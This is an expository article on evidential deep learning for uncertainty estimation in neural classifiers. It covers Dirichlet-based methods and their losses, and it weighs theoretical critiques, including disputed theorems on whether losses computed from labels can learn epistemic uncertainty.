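# Evidential deep learning: theoretical and empirical critiques of its uncertainty estimates

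## What is an evidential network, and what does its uncertainty score claim to measure?

Evidential deep learning is a family of methods for making one neural network output, in a single run, both a prediction and a score meant to measure how much knowledge the network lacks when making it. Its name and best-known form come from *Evidential Deep Learning to Quantify Classification Uncertainty* (2018) by Sensoy, Kaplan and Kandemir. *Prior and Posterior Networks* (2021), a survey by Ulmer, Hardmeier and Frellsen, reports that engineers have since tried the approach in autonomous driving, remote sensing and medical screening. Much of its appeal is that it takes less computation than older methods, which need several networks, or many runs of one network, for every input. Since 2022 theorists have disputed whether the score tracks missing knowledge at all, and the dispute depends on details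 of what the network computes and how engineers train it.

### A confident answer about an unfamiliar object

Suppose an engineer trains an ordinary classifier to sort images of vehicles into tanks, trucks and cars, and someone then feeds it a picture of a combine harvester. The network computes one number per class, $z_1, z_2, z_3$, and a function called the softmax turns these into probabilities:

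$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

The three probabilities add up to one whatever the image shows. The network has no output for "none of these", so it can assign 0.98 to tank even when the image shows none of the three classes. Sensoy and colleagues demonstrated the problem by rotating a handwritten digit 1 in steps and classifying it with a small image network. The network classified the digit as a 2 between 60 and 100 degrees and as a 5 between 110 and 130 degrees, assigning high probability to these wrong answers.

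Researchers usually divide uncertainty into two kinds, and both can affect the vehicle classifier's predictions. Aleatoric uncertainty comes from randomness in the outcome itself, and more data cannot reduce it. For example, a thermal image might be taken from so far away that tanks and trucks leave exactly the same smudge. If half of such smudges are tanks and half are trucks, a million more labelled smudges would not change that. Epistemic uncertainty comes from lack of knowledge, and more data should reduce it. The image of the harvester may be perfectly sharp, and a few hundred labelled harvesters in the training set would resolve the uncertainty. *Posterior Network* (Charpentier, Zügner and Günnemann, 2020) uses a fair coin to illustrate aleatoric uncertainty and an image of an unknown object to illustrate epistemic uncertainty.

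The two kinds of uncertainty have different remedies. A better sensor or a closer look might help with the smudge, while the harvester requires new training data or a human. But a softmax output doesn't distinguish the two. Ulmer and colleagues point out that if the network returns one half for tank and one half for truck, the user cannot tell whether the input is ambiguous or the network lacks the knowledge to classify it.

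### Three pictures of the Dirichlet distribution

An evidential network predicts a second-order distribution, which is a probability distribution over the possible probability distributions of the outcome. With three classes, these possible distributions form a triangle. Each corner represents certainty in one class, each point inside represents one set of three probabilities, and the centre represents a probability of one third for each class. An evidential network outputs a density over the whole triangle, rather than the single point that an ordinary classifier outputs.

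For classification that density is nearly always a Dirichlet distribution, which has one positive parameter $\alpha_k$ per class:

$$\mathrm{Dir}(p \mid \alpha) \propto \prod_{k=1}^{K} p_k^{\alpha_k - 1}$$

The ratios between the parameters fix where the average lies. Their sum $S = \sum_k \alpha_k$, the total concentration, fixes how tightly the density gathers around that average. Malinin and Gales (2018), in *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, drew the shapes that a well-behaved network ought to produce, and the later literature has largely kept them:

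- A peak at one corner, as with parameters (28, 1, 1). The network has settled on a class. This is the sharp image of a tank.
- A peak in the middle, as with (10, 10, 10). The density is concentrated, so the network is sure of the probabilities, and the probabilities happen to be even. This is an input that really could be any of the three.
- A flat density, which is (1, 1, 1). Every set of probabilities is as plausible as every other. This is where the harvester belongs.

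The parameters can also be read as counts, which is where the word "evidence" comes from. In textbook Bayesian statistics, someone who starts from the flat distribution (1, 1, 1) and observes 27 tanks and nothing else ends up with (28, 1, 1). Each observation adds one to the parameter of its class, so $S$ grows with the number of observations and the density tightens. Few would object to calling the remaining spread epistemic. An evidential network outputs numbers of the same form for every image, but there are no earlier observations to count for a given image. The network produces whatever counts its training has led it to produce, and most of the later criticism concerns this use of learned outputs in place of observed counts.

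### The 2018 method, step by step

Sensoy and colleagues change very little in the network itself. They remove the softmax and put in its place a function that cannot go below zero, such as the ReLU, which replaces negative values by zero. The outputs are then non-negative numbers $e_1, \dots, e_K$, which they read as the evidence for each class. They add one to each, which gives the Dirichlet parameters:

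$$\alpha_k = e_k + 1, \qquad S = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \alpha_k$$

The class probabilities are the ratios $\hat p_k = \alpha_k / S$, the average of the Dirichlet distribution. The uncertainty score is the number of classes divided by the total concentration:

$$u = \frac{K}{S}$$

Later papers call this score vacuity. With no evidence, $S = K$ and vacuity is 1; it falls towards 0 as evidence accumulates. The construction comes from subjective logic, a formal theory of opinions in which each class receives a belief $b_k = e_k / S$ and the remainder $u$ expresses "I do not know". The beliefs and $u$ add up to one. In the three researchers' ten-class example, a belief of 0.8 in the first class leaves $u = 0.2$, so $S = 10/0.2 = 50$ and the evidence for that class is 40. They explicitly present $u$ as the epistemic uncertainty of the classification.

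Here is the same arithmetic for the vehicle classifier, in the order tank, truck, car. The last two columns are in natural-log units.

| Case | Evidence | Dirichlet parameters | Class probabilities | Vacuity | Entropy of the probabilities | Mutual information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strong evidence for one class | 27, 0, 0 | 28, 1, 1 | 0.93, 0.03, 0.03 | 0.10 | 0.29 | 0.03 |
| Strong evidence for every class | 9, 9, 9 | 10, 10, 10 | 0.33, 0.33, 0.33 | 0.10 | 1.10 | 0.03 |
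| Almost no evidence | 0.3, 0, 0 | 1.3, 1, 1 | 0.39, 0.30, 0.30 | 0.91 | 1.09 | 0.25 |

Entropy measures how evenly the class probabilities are spread, and it can also be computed for an ordinary classifier. It is nearly the same in the second and third rows, so entropy alone would barely distinguish the ambiguous input from the unfamiliar one. Vacuity is 0.10 for the ambiguous input and 0.91 for the unfamiliar one.

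Mutual information is the main rival to vacuity as a score. It subtracts from the entropy of the average prediction the average entropy of the individual points in the triangle:

$$I = H\big(\mathbb{E}[p]\big) - \mathbb{E}\big[H(p)\big]$$

The first term represents total uncertainty and the second represents the aleatoric part, so their difference represents the epistemic part. Ulmer and colleagues describe this difference as how much one would learn about the true class probabilities from being told the label. If the density is concentrated tightly on one point, the two terms nearly cancel, even if that point gives each of three classes a probability of one third. The difference has an exact formula for a Dirichlet distribution, so it can be computed without sampling.

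The two scores agree in the table, but they are different functions, and vacuity depends on the Dirichlet parameters only through their sum. Researchers do not agree on which score to use. Jürgens, Meinert and colleagues (2024) tabulated sixteen methods in *Is Epistemic Uncertainty Faithfully Represented by Evidential Deep Learning Methods?* Some use the sum of the parameters, others use mutual information, most of the regression papers use a variance, and one uses entropy.

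### The loss

Training data contain labels and no evidence counts. The evidence therefore has to come out of the loss, the quantity that training minimises. With $y_k$ equal to 1 for the correct class and 0 for the others, the loss that Sensoy and colleagues chose for one image is

$$\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left[(y_k - \hat p_k)^2 + \frac{\hat p_k(1-\hat p_k)}{S+1}\right] + \lambda\, \mathrm{KL}\big[\mathrm{Dir}(\tilde\alpha)\,\|\,\mathrm{Dir}(1,\dots,1)\big]$$

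The sum in brackets is the expected squared error, averaged over the whole Dirichlet distribution. It splits into the squared error of the average prediction and the variance around that prediction. The variance shrinks as $S$ grows, so this term favours more evidence. Sensoy and colleagues prove that the variance is always smaller than the error term for each class, and they conclude that fitting the label takes priority. They also tried two losses based on logarithms, but dropped them because the networks produced excessively high beliefs and trained less stably.

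The second term penalizes the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a standard measure of how far one distribution is from another, between the Dirichlet distribution with parameters $\tilde\alpha$ and the flat Dirichlet distribution. The parameters $\tilde\alpha$ are the network's own, except that the one for the correct class is reset to 1, so the penalty applies only to evidence for wrong classes. The regularizer weight $\lambda$ sets the penalty's strength. In the 2018 experiments, $\lambda$ rose from 0 to 1 over the first ten passes through the training data, because a full penalty from the start could have pushed misclassified images to the flat distribution before the network could learn to classify them.

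The first row of the table has 27 units of evidence for tank. If the image does show a tank, the squared-error part of the loss is about 0.01 and the penalty is zero. If it shows a truck, the squared-error part is 1.81 and the penalty is 4.11, for a total loss of 5.92 at $\lambda = 1$. In the third row, which has almost no evidence, the loss is 0.70 for a tank and 0.93 for a truck. Strong evidence therefore gives the lowest loss when it is for the right class and by far the highest when it is for the wrong one. On training images that the network keeps getting wrong, it gets a lower loss by outputting little evidence.

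However, that calculation includes only training images, so the loss has no term for unfamiliar images such as harvesters. Sensoy and colleagues assume that a network that learns to give low evidence to hard training images will also give low evidence to unfamiliar kinds of images, which has to be tested by experiment.

Shen, Ryu and colleagues (2024), in *Are Uncertainty Quantification Capabilities of Evidential Deep Learning a Mirage?*, simplify the penalty in the 2018 loss by taking the divergence over the whole Dirichlet distribution, including the correct class. In the tank example, this changes the penalty on a confident, correct answer from zero to 4.11. Several other evidential methods use a penalty of this kind, so the simplification is not arbitrary, but a theorem about the simplified loss does not automatically hold for the original.

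### Relatives of the method

Other designs also come up throughout the debate. Prior networks, proposed by Malinin and Gales, are trained on examples from outside the task as well as ordinary ones. The loss pulls the Dirichlet distribution towards a sharp peak on ordinary examples and towards flatness on the outside ones. Posterior networks, proposed by Charpentier and colleagues, don't need outside examples. They calculate the evidence for a class by multiplying the number of its training examples by an estimate of how densely such examples lie around the new input.

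Evidential regression applies the same idea to predicting a quantity, such as the distance to an obstacle. *Deep Evidential Regression* (2019) trains a network to output four numbers that describe a distribution over the mean and variance of a bell curve. The expected variance serves as aleatoric uncertainty and the variance of the mean as epistemic uncertainty. The paper itself lists tuning the regularizer weight as one of the method's primary limitations.

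All of these methods are usually compared with a deep ensemble, which is several networks trained separately on the same task, whose disagreement serves as epistemic uncertainty. If five networks with different random starting points all return "tank", the training data presumably determined that answer; if their predictions scatter over the triangle, the data did not. Five networks take five times the training and five runs for every new image. *Regression Prior Networks* (2020) describes a prior network as a single model that emulates an ensemble, but acknowledges that its predictions are only as good as a single model's, which typically means worse than the ensemble's.

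### How researchers test the scores

Researchers have no ground truth for an image's epistemic uncertainty, so they usually test the score indirectly, by checking whether it is high where it should be.

One group of tests uses distribution shift, a difference between the inputs seen in use and those seen in training, such as the same tanks under snow or through a dirty lens. The extreme case is an out-of-distribution input, which is of a kind absent from the training data, such as the harvester. The experimenter mixes familiar and unfamiliar inputs and checks whether the score separates them. The result is usually summarized by the AUROC, the chance that the score ranks a random positive case (here an unfamiliar input) above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.

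In Malinin and Gales's experiments, a prior network for CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, detected photographs of house numbers with an AUROC of 0.985, compared with 0.908 for the entropy of an ordinary classifier. The prior network's training had included examples from outside CIFAR-10. It had no such advantage at detecting its own mistakes on CIFAR-10 photographs, where it scored 0.922 and the ordinary classifier scored 0.924.

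The AUROC depends only on the order of the scores, so multiplying every score by ten doesn't change it. Jürgens and colleagues stress that tasks like this one need only relative uncertainty, so success in them cannot show that a particular value, such as a vacuity of 0.3, means anything by itself.

Selective classification is a test that more closely resembles practical use. The system withholds its answer on the cases it scores as most uncertain, perhaps passing them to a person, and the experimenter measures accuracy on the rest. Sensoy and colleagues found that accuracy on the remaining cases rose to 100% as they lowered the maximum vacuity allowed, both on handwritten digits and on photographs from five CIFAR-10 classes. A curve of accuracy against threshold doesn't show how many cases the system answered at each point, and a system that withholds nearly all its answers can be very accurate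 on the few it gives.

### The three claimed advantages

Shen and colleagues summarize proponents' case for evidential networks as three claims: the networks take little compute to run, they perform well in practice (especially at detecting out-of-distribution inputs), and they separate the two kinds of uncertainty.

There is little dispute that running one network once takes less computation than using five networks or five runs, and the exact formulas for vacuity and mutual information add almost none. Accuracy can suffer, though not on every dataset. The 2018 network matched its competitors on handwritten digits, at 99.3%, and reached 83% on the five photograph classes, against 76% for an ordinary network. But on CIFAR-100, which has a hundred classes, Pandey, Choi and Yu (2025), in *Generalized Regularized Evidential Deep Learning Models*, report an accuracy of around 36% for an evidential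 network with the 2018 loss and the ReLU, nearly 40 points below a standard softmax classifier. They trace the gap to images with zero evidence, for which the loss provides no training signal.

The second claim has a good deal of experimental support, and the house-number result is typical of it. The 2018 evidence is a little less direct than readers tend to assume. Sensoy and colleagues trained on digits and tested on letters, then trained on five classes of photographs and tested on five others. Both times, their network was far more uncertain than the alternatives, including a deep ensemble. But they scored every method by the entropy of its class probabilities, to be fair to methods that have no vacuity score. The results therefore show that the network's class probabilities became more even on unfamiliar images, without testing vacuity itself.

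The third claim, that the network can separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity, is the distinctive one. Malinin and Gales tested this by adding heavy noise to the digit images in both training and testing, so that familiar inputs became ambiguous too, and then using the network to pick out characters from other alphabets. The entropy of an ordinary classifier fell to an AUROC of 0.584, close to guessing. The differential entropy of the Dirichlet distribution, which measures only how flat the distribution is, still reached 0.998. So a second-order distribution can separate ambiguity from unfamiliarity, at least after training on examples of both. But the separation also depends on the choice of score, because mutual information, computed from the same network, dropped to 0.223, which means it mostly ranked the familiar digits as stranger than the new characters.

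Malinin and Gales treat unfamiliarity as a third kind of uncertainty, which they call distributional, separate from uncertainty about the network's internal parameters. Shen and colleagues, like most of the critics, count it as a form of epistemic uncertainty. This difference matters because a single trained network has one fixed set of internal parameters, so it contains no record of the other networks that the same data might have produced, which are what an ensemble samples. Any epistemic uncertainty that an evidential network reports must therefore come from the spread of its predicted Dirichlet distribution.

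Ulmer and colleagues, who are broadly sympathetic to the approach, illustrate the hope with the Iris data, which contains petal measurements of three flower species. They trained one evidential network and an ensemble of fifty. For a point far from all the measurements, the evidential network returned an almost flat density, while the ensemble favoured two of the species. For another point, in a gap between species and also without training examples nearby, the evidential network concentrated its density on one species, with only some density left for the others. Two points on a toy problem are weak evidence for or against the approach. In the same survey, they warn that the corner, centre and flat pictures are idealised, and that ordinary training does not push a network towards them.

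Malinin and Gales note that scaling all the parameters by the same factor leaves the class probabilities unchanged. For example, (28, 1, 1) and (280, 10, 10) yield identical probabilities. The standard classification loss depends only on these probabilities, so training on labels with that loss leaves the total concentration undetermined. A prior network determines it using outside examples and a target concentration that the designer sets by hand. The 2018 method uses the variance term and the penalty with its weight $\lambda$.

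## Can a network learn how much it does not know by minimising a loss on labels?

In *Pitfalls of Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification through Loss Minimisation*, Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2022) argue that the losses used to train evidential networks do not favour accurate estimates of epistemic uncertainty, because the labels provide no correct value to compare those estimates with. One of their three theorems turned out to be false, but the main conclusion still holds, and the corrected version is stronger than the original in one respect.

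### What labels are evidence of

Labels carry information about class probabilities. Each label for the ambiguous thermal smudge is a random draw from its class probabilities, and over many draws the label frequencies approach those probabilities. A training set seldom has more than one label for exactly the same image, so the network has to rely on the labels of similar images, which Bengs and colleagues treat as the usual solution.

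Estimating a second-order distribution in the same way would require draws from it. For one smudge, these would be probability vectors such as (0.5, 0.5), (0.6, 0.4) and (0.45, 0.55). Bengs and colleagues point out that such data cannot exist even in principle, because the true class probabilities of a given image are constant. The second-order distribution describes what someone believes about those probabilities.

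Beliefs also depend on more than the data. Two statisticians with the same labels but different prior assumptions will be uncertain to different degrees. A more flexible model leaves more uncertainty because it can fit the same labels in more ways. Bengs and colleagues conclude that there is no true second-order distribution that a loss could reward a network for predicting. They write that learning at this level appears to be necessarily Bayesian, which means that it needs a prior and the prior affects the answer.

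This doesn't yet show that minimising a loss must fail. A Bayesian posterior isn't a property of the data either, but we can compute it from labels and a prior, and it describes ignorance well. To show that evidential losses fail, Bengs and colleagues have to look at what minimising them produces.

### Why the same approach works for probabilities

Ordinary classifiers learn probabilities from labels because their losses are proper scoring rules. A scoring rule is proper if forecasters get the best expected score by reporting the probabilities they believe, and strictly proper if any other report has a worse expected score. *Uncertainty Quantification for Machine Learning* (2025) traces the idea to Savage's 1971 work on elicitation and its development to Gneiting and Raftery in 2007.

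Take a coin that lands heads with probability 0.7, and write $y = 1$ for heads and $y = 0$ for tails. A forecaster announces a probability of heads $q$ and pays $(q-y)^2$. The expected payment is

$$0.7(1-q)^2 + 0.3q^2 = (q-0.7)^2 + 0.21$$

which is lowest at $q = 0.7$ and nowhere else. The logarithmic loss has the same property. So a network trained on many tosses can arrive at 0.7 although every label it received was a 0 or a 1.

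Some losses are minimised by a probability other than the one the forecaster believes. Suppose a forecaster believes a coin has a 0.7 chance of landing heads, calls heads with probability $q$, and incurs a loss of 1 for each wrong call. The expected loss is $0.7 - 0.4q$, which is 0.42 if the forecaster calls heads 70% of the time and reaches its minimum of 0.30 if it always calls heads. Bengs and colleagues mention this effect because evidential losses reproduce it in the network's distribution over class probabilities.

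### Seven heads in ten tosses

They reduce the problem to repeated tosses of a coin, which amounts to showing the learner the same input again and again. The second-order distribution is then a density over the probability of heads, $\theta$, and the two-class Dirichlet distribution is called the Beta distribution.

Suppose the coin lands heads 7 times in 10 tosses. A Bayesian who starts from a flat density over the probability of heads ends up with Beta(8, 4), whose standard deviation is about 0.131. After 700 heads in 1,000 tosses, the same Bayesian would have Beta(701, 301), with a standard deviation of about 0.014. The proportion of heads is the same in both samples, but the standard deviation is about nine times smaller with the larger sample.

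An evidential loss without a regularizer takes a loss for a single probability and averages it over the predicted density $Q$. If $Q$ has mean $m$ and variance $v$, and 70% of the tosses were heads, the average squared error is

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim Q}\big[(\theta - y_n)^2\big] = (m-0.7)^2 + 0.21 + v$$

Any spread adds to the loss, so the loss is lowest when the mean is $m = 0.7$ and the spread is $v = 0$. The distribution therefore collapses to a single point at 0.7, whether the data contain ten tosses or a thousand.

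| Second-order distribution | Standard deviation | Average loss when 70% of tosses are heads |
|---|---|---|
| Beta(8, 4) | 0.131 | 0.2282 |
| Beta(701, 301) | 0.014 | 0.2102 |
| Point at 0.7 | 0 | 0.2100 |

Beta(8, 4) is the right answer after ten tosses, and it has the highest loss of the three.

This doesn't depend on squared error. Jensen's inequality states that the value of a convex function at an average is never larger than the average of its values:

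$$L_1\big(\mathbb{E}_{\theta\sim Q}[\theta],\, y\big) \le \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim Q}\big[L_1(\theta, y)\big]$$

Replacing a density with a point at its mean therefore never raises the loss, and always lowers it if the loss is strictly convex, as squared error and log-loss are. Bengs and colleagues explain the averaged loss as the expected loss of someone who draws a probability at random from $Q$ and uses it as the forecast. That person would do better to forecast the mean every time.

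If $Q$ has to be a Beta distribution, the loss has no minimiser. It keeps falling as the two parameters grow in the ratio 7 to 3, so the total concentration goes to infinity and vacuity goes to zero. For concave losses, which are rare in machine learning, the minimiser is a point mass at $\theta = 1$. This expresses certainty that the coin always lands heads, even though three of the ten tosses were tails.

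### What an appropriate loss would have to do

Bengs and colleagues call a second-order loss appropriate if its minimiser meets two requirements:

- Uncertainty falls with data. Averaged over possible samples, one more observation never increases it, and at some sample size it really does decrease.
- Uncertainty vanishes in the limit. As the sample grows without bound, the minimiser converges to a point at the true probability.

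The averaging is needed because a single observation can reasonably make someone less certain. After ten heads in a row, the Bayesian's standard deviation is 0.077, and a tail on the eleventh toss raises it to 0.096.

Theorem 1 in the 2022 paper states that an averaged loss without a regulariser is never appropriate if the underlying loss satisfies Jensen's inequality. At every sample size, the minimiser puts all its probability on a single point, so it expresses no uncertainty. For a proper loss, this point approaches the true probability as the sample grows, and uncertainty is zero in the limit. But uncertainty is already zero after ten tosses, so it cannot fall with more data.

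The coin supports a broader conclusion than the theorem does. Let $L(Q, y)$ be any loss whatsoever that scores a second-order prediction against one label. Its average over the tosses is

$$0.7\,L(Q, \text{heads}) + 0.3\,L(Q, \text{tails})$$

for 7 heads in 10 and for 700 in 1,000. The two samples give the same function of $Q$ and so the same minimiser, which means that no such loss can lead to Beta(8, 4) in one case and Beta(701, 301) in the other. If the minimiser changes continuously with the proportion of heads, the two requirements contradict each other. Vanishing uncertainty in the limit, for every possible coin, forces the minimiser to be a point for every proportion of heads, and then there is never any uncertainty to reduce.

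The number of tosses is informative about ignorance, but averaging a loss over single labels discards that number. Bengs and colleagues similarly note that a nearly flat density is fine when $N$ is small and poor when $N$ is large, so nobody can judge $Q$ from a single label.

### Adding a penalty for confidence

With a regularizer, in the form that Bengs and colleagues analyse, the loss for one label is

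$$\mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim Q}\big[L_1(\theta, y)\big] + \lambda\,\mathrm{KL}\big[Q\,\|\,Q_0\big]$$

where $Q_0$ is the flat density. This has a respectable Bayesian origin. Bissiri, Holmes and Walker showed in 2016 that a posterior minimises a sum of expected loss and divergence from the prior. With log-loss summed over the ten tosses, and one divergence term of weight 1 for the whole sample, the minimiser is exactly Beta(8, 4). A loss on labels can therefore produce the right answer for a coin.

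The Bayesian sum includes the penalty once, so the penalty's influence shrinks as tosses accumulate. The evidential loss adds the penalty again for every label, so the penalty grows at the same rate as the data-fit term, and more data never outweigh it.

Bengs and colleagues raise some simpler objections before stating theorems about this loss. The minimiser's uncertainty is supposed to describe the learner's knowledge of the coin, but it depends on the choice of squared error or log-loss. It also depends on the coin's bias. With squared error, moving from the flat density to a point at the truth lowers the expected loss by 0.33 if the coin always lands heads, but by only 0.08 if the coin is fair. A fixed penalty can therefore make the density for the fair coin much flatter, even if the learner knows both biases exactly. They write that a flat density in that case should be read as "knowing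 the prediction does not matter".

The remaining two theorems concern the regulariser weight $\lambda$. Theorem 2 assumes a strictly proper first-order loss that does not change too abruptly near the truth. Under this assumption, uncertainty does not vanish in the limit if $\lambda$ is too large. According to Theorem 3, if $\lambda$ is too small, the minimiser is a point at every sample size, just as it is without a penalty. Bengs and colleagues acknowledge that some values of $\lambda$ might lie between these two ranges, where neither theorem applies.

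They also consider letting $\lambda$ decrease as the sample grows, but object that the designer would then be controlling the uncertainty from outside. This objection is weak for the coin, because log-loss with $\lambda = 1/N$ gives exactly the Bayesian posterior, so the choice of $\lambda$ is not arbitrary. The objection is stronger for images, where the uncertainty should depend on how many labels are relevant to each image. A training set might contain ten thousand pictures of one kind of truck and twenty of another, and a single $\lambda$ for the whole set cannot be right for both.

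### The dispute over the proofs

Shen and colleagues found an error in the proofs of Theorems 2 and 3. Both proofs take the entropy of a point mass to be zero, but the relevant quantity for a continuous density is differential entropy, which is minus infinity for a point mass.

The differential entropy of a density that is uniform over an interval of width $w$ is $\ln w$. This is 0 for the whole range from 0 to 1, −2.3 for a width of 0.1 and −6.9 for a width of 0.001, and it falls without limit as the interval shrinks to a point. For the coin, the penalty is $-\lambda$ times the differential entropy, so any positive $\lambda$ gives a point an infinite penalty. In the proofs, a point has zero penalty, the same as the flat density.

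Correcting the error sinks Theorem 3. With squared error, 70% heads and a uniform density of width $w$ centred on 0.7, the loss per toss is

$$0.21 + \frac{w^2}{12} - \lambda \ln w$$

and the best width is $\sqrt{6\lambda}$. For $\lambda = 0.0001$ that is about 0.024, which is narrow, but it isn't a point. No positive $\lambda$ brings the width to zero. Using the entropy of a discrete distribution, for which a point really does have entropy zero, would not rescue the theorem. On a finite grid of values, the minimiser still puts some probability on every value whenever $\lambda$ is positive.

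The width $\sqrt{6\lambda}$ does not depend on $N$, so it stays the same even with an infinite sample, which strengthens Theorem 2. Shen and colleagues prove the general result differently, by deriving the exact optimum for a wide class of evidential losses. For every positive $\lambda$, the optimum keeps some spread however large the sample. Their proof does not need the smoothness assumption in the original Theorem 2.

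The error doesn't affect Theorem 1, which involves no penalty. Theorem 1 covers $\lambda = 0$, where uncertainty is zero from the start, and the corrected Theorem 2 covers every fixed positive $\lambda$, where uncertainty never vanishes. Together they close the gap that Bengs and colleagues had left between their two ranges of $\lambda$. Their claim that a small $\lambda$ produces complete certainty is false, but their claim that no fixed $\lambda$ makes the loss appropriate is true and now has a better proof.

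Theorem 2 does not cover the 2018 loss, whose penalty exempts the correct class, but the broader argument from the coin still applies because that loss also scores one label at a time.

Shen and colleagues thank Bengs in their acknowledgements for discussions of the literature. Bengs and his co-authors do not seem to have published a reply about the proofs.

### A simulation that may have used a different loss

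The 2022 paper also reports a simulation, which sits awkwardly with its theory. Bengs and colleagues simulated a fair coin and a coin that lands heads 5% of the time, with samples of 10 to 100,000 tosses and $\lambda$ from 0 to 10. For each sample they searched for the minimiser among mixtures of two Dirichlet distributions, using squared error, and averaged the results over ten runs. They measured uncertainty by dividing the range from 0 to 1 into 1,000 bins and computing the entropy in bits, so that a point scores 0 and the flat density scores 9.97. These are the rounded averages for the fair coin at three values of $\lambda$:

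| λ | 10 tosses | 100 | 1,000 | 10,000 | 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 7.4 | 6.5 | 4.9 | 3.4 | 1.6 |
| 1 | 9.6 | 8.2 | 6.4 | 4.9 | 3.2 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 6.5 | 4.9 |

At $\lambda = 0$ and $\lambda = 0.00001$, the entropy was zero for every sample size.

In every row of the table, uncertainty falls steadily as the sample grows. Yet Bengs and colleagues conclude that uncertainty does not decrease with sample size, and they argue theoretically that it shouldn't, because the loss contains one penalty per training example. They emphasise that at large $\lambda$ the minimiser is still far from a point mass, even for huge samples. They also find it suspicious that the two coins give nearly the same values, which they take as a sign that $\lambda$ sets the uncertainty regardless of the data.

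The entropy values depend almost entirely on the ratio $N/\lambda$. This ratio is 10,000 for 1,000 tosses at $\lambda = 0.1$, 10,000 tosses at $\lambda = 1$ and 100,000 tosses at $\lambda = 10$, and the printed entropies are 4.869, 4.935 and 4.870 bits. A single penalty for the whole sample would produce this pattern. With squared error, the minimiser of such a loss is close to a bell curve with variance $\lambda/(2N)$, which has an entropy of 4.87 bits at this ratio. The variance formula doesn't contain the probability of heads, which would also explain why the two coins look alike. With one penalty per toss, the entropy for the fair coin at $\lambda = 0.1$ would stay at about 9.7 bits for every sample size.

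The most likely explanation is that the simulation applied the penalty once per sample, contrary to the paper's own definition. This is only an inference from the numbers, and one entry doesn't fit it. Ten tosses at $\lambda = 0.00001$ give a ratio of a million, for which the formula predicts about 1.5 bits, but the printed value is zero. The appendix doesn't settle the matter, because it doesn't specify how the penalty enters. It repeats the procedure with three classes, and the entropy at $\lambda = 10$ also falls, from 10.2 to 1.4 bits for equally likely classes.

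If the inference is right, the rows with a sizeable penalty show roughly what Bayesian learning looks like and are not evidence about the loss in the theorems. The zeros at $\lambda = 0.00001$ do not support Theorem 3, because a density much narrower than a thousandth can fit into a single bin, where it gets the same score as a point. The 2022 paper's case against evidential losses must therefore depend on the mathematics.

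These theorems describe exact minimisers for labelled inputs. Real training stops before reaching one, and the theorems do not predict what a network will output for an unfamiliar input such as the harvester. Bengs and colleagues accept that most published work reports good results, but argue that the reasons are not always clear.

### Could some other loss work?

The 2022 theorems cover only the losses proposed by then, and the paper ends with a plan to find an appropriate loss or prove that none exists. Bengs, Hüllermeier and Waegeman (2023) pursue that plan in *On Second-Order Scoring Rules for Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification* by extending proper scoring rules to second-order predictions.

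Imagine a forecaster whose belief about a coin is the density $Q$ and who announces a density $\hat Q$, which may be different. By the forecaster's own lights, the coin's probability of heads is a draw from $Q$, and the toss is then a draw from that probability. The expected loss is

$$S(\hat Q, Q) = \mathbb{E}_{\theta \sim Q}\Big[\mathbb{E}_{y \sim \theta}\big[L(\hat Q, y)\big]\Big]$$

The rule is proper if announcing $\hat Q = Q$ gives the lowest expected loss, and strictly proper if every other announcement gives a higher one. This definition works without a ground-truth second-order distribution because it concerns only whether the forecaster has a reason to report the belief they already hold.

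In their main theorem for classification, Bengs and colleagues prove that a loss cannot be proper if it falls into either of two groups. The first contains continuous losses that are lower exactly when the average predicted probability of the observed label is higher. The second contains losses that, for some label, are lower for a prediction that gives that label a lower average probability, provided the losses for the other labels meet a side condition. They say this happens when a regularizer pulls predictions towards the flat density, as in the 2018 method. They prove a similar theorem for regression. They also note that the two groups do not cover every possible loss, and conclude only that there "seems to be" no suitable loss.

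A shorter argument settles the question for strictly proper rules. Suppose three forecasters hold these beliefs about a coin:

- The coin is exactly fair.
- The coin has either two heads or two tails, and both are equally likely.
- Every probability of heads between 0 and 1 is equally plausible.

All three expect heads with probability one half on the next toss, so they expect the same loss from any announcement $\hat Q$, $\tfrac12 L(\hat Q, \text{heads}) + \tfrac12 L(\hat Q, \text{tails})$, and the same announcement is best for all of them. Under a strictly proper rule, each would have a different best announcement. In general, the expected loss $S(\hat Q, Q)$ depends on $Q$ only through its mean, so no loss on single labels, including those outside the two groups in the theorem, can be strictly proper for second-order distributions.

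Training data with more than one label per image would help, because two tosses of the same coin can distinguish the three beliefs. The probability of two equal results is one half for the fair coin, one for the double-sided coin and two thirds for the flat belief. But a typical training set has only one label per image.

The theorem is slightly too strong, at least as printed in the January 2023 preprint. The loss $(\hat m - y)^2$, where $\hat m$ is the mean of the reported density, is a counterexample. It is proper, because reporting one's true belief gives the right mean and therefore the lowest expected loss. The theorem implies that it cannot be proper, because it is continuous and is lower exactly when the average probability of the observed label is higher. The proof fails here because it requires a belief whose mean $m$ satisfies an inequality that, for this loss, becomes $m < m/2$,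 which no positive number satisfies. This exception does not help an evidential network, however, because every density with the right mean gets the same score, so minimising the loss does not favour any particular spread.

Jürgens and colleagues, including all three authors from the 2023 paper, later described its result more narrowly, as showing that existing second-order losses do not lead to proper scores. They also write that nobody can expect a definite answer about the right way to represent epistemic uncertainty.

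### The reply that a known target changes the problem

Shen and colleagues object that the 2023 result applies fairly narrowly. It covers objectives that score the prediction against a label, where the label is sampled from probabilities that were themselves sampled from a target distribution. If the target distribution is available, a designer can instead minimise the KL divergence between target and prediction. That divergence is zero only when the two distributions match, so it rewards the correct spread. Distillation, which trains one network to reproduce the outputs of several others, uses an objective of this kind.

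The reply is correct for distillation, and it fits well with Bengs and colleagues' argument that learning a second-order distribution would take a sample of probability vectors. Several separately trained networks supply such a sample for each image. Their vectors are different estimates of the class probabilities, so they can vary even though the true probabilities are constant. But the information about ignorance then comes from training several networks, not from the labels alone.

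Shen and colleagues extend the objection to ordinary evidential losses, because they can rewrite those losses as KL divergences too. The reply is much less convincing for these losses. The rewritten loss is the same as the original up to scaling and constants, so it still scores a predicted distribution against one label and cannot distinguish the three beliefs about the coin. Its target comes from the label, the prior and $\lambda$, and Shen and colleagues acknowledge that this target may not be meaningful.

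## How much of the reported uncertainty is set by the regularizer?

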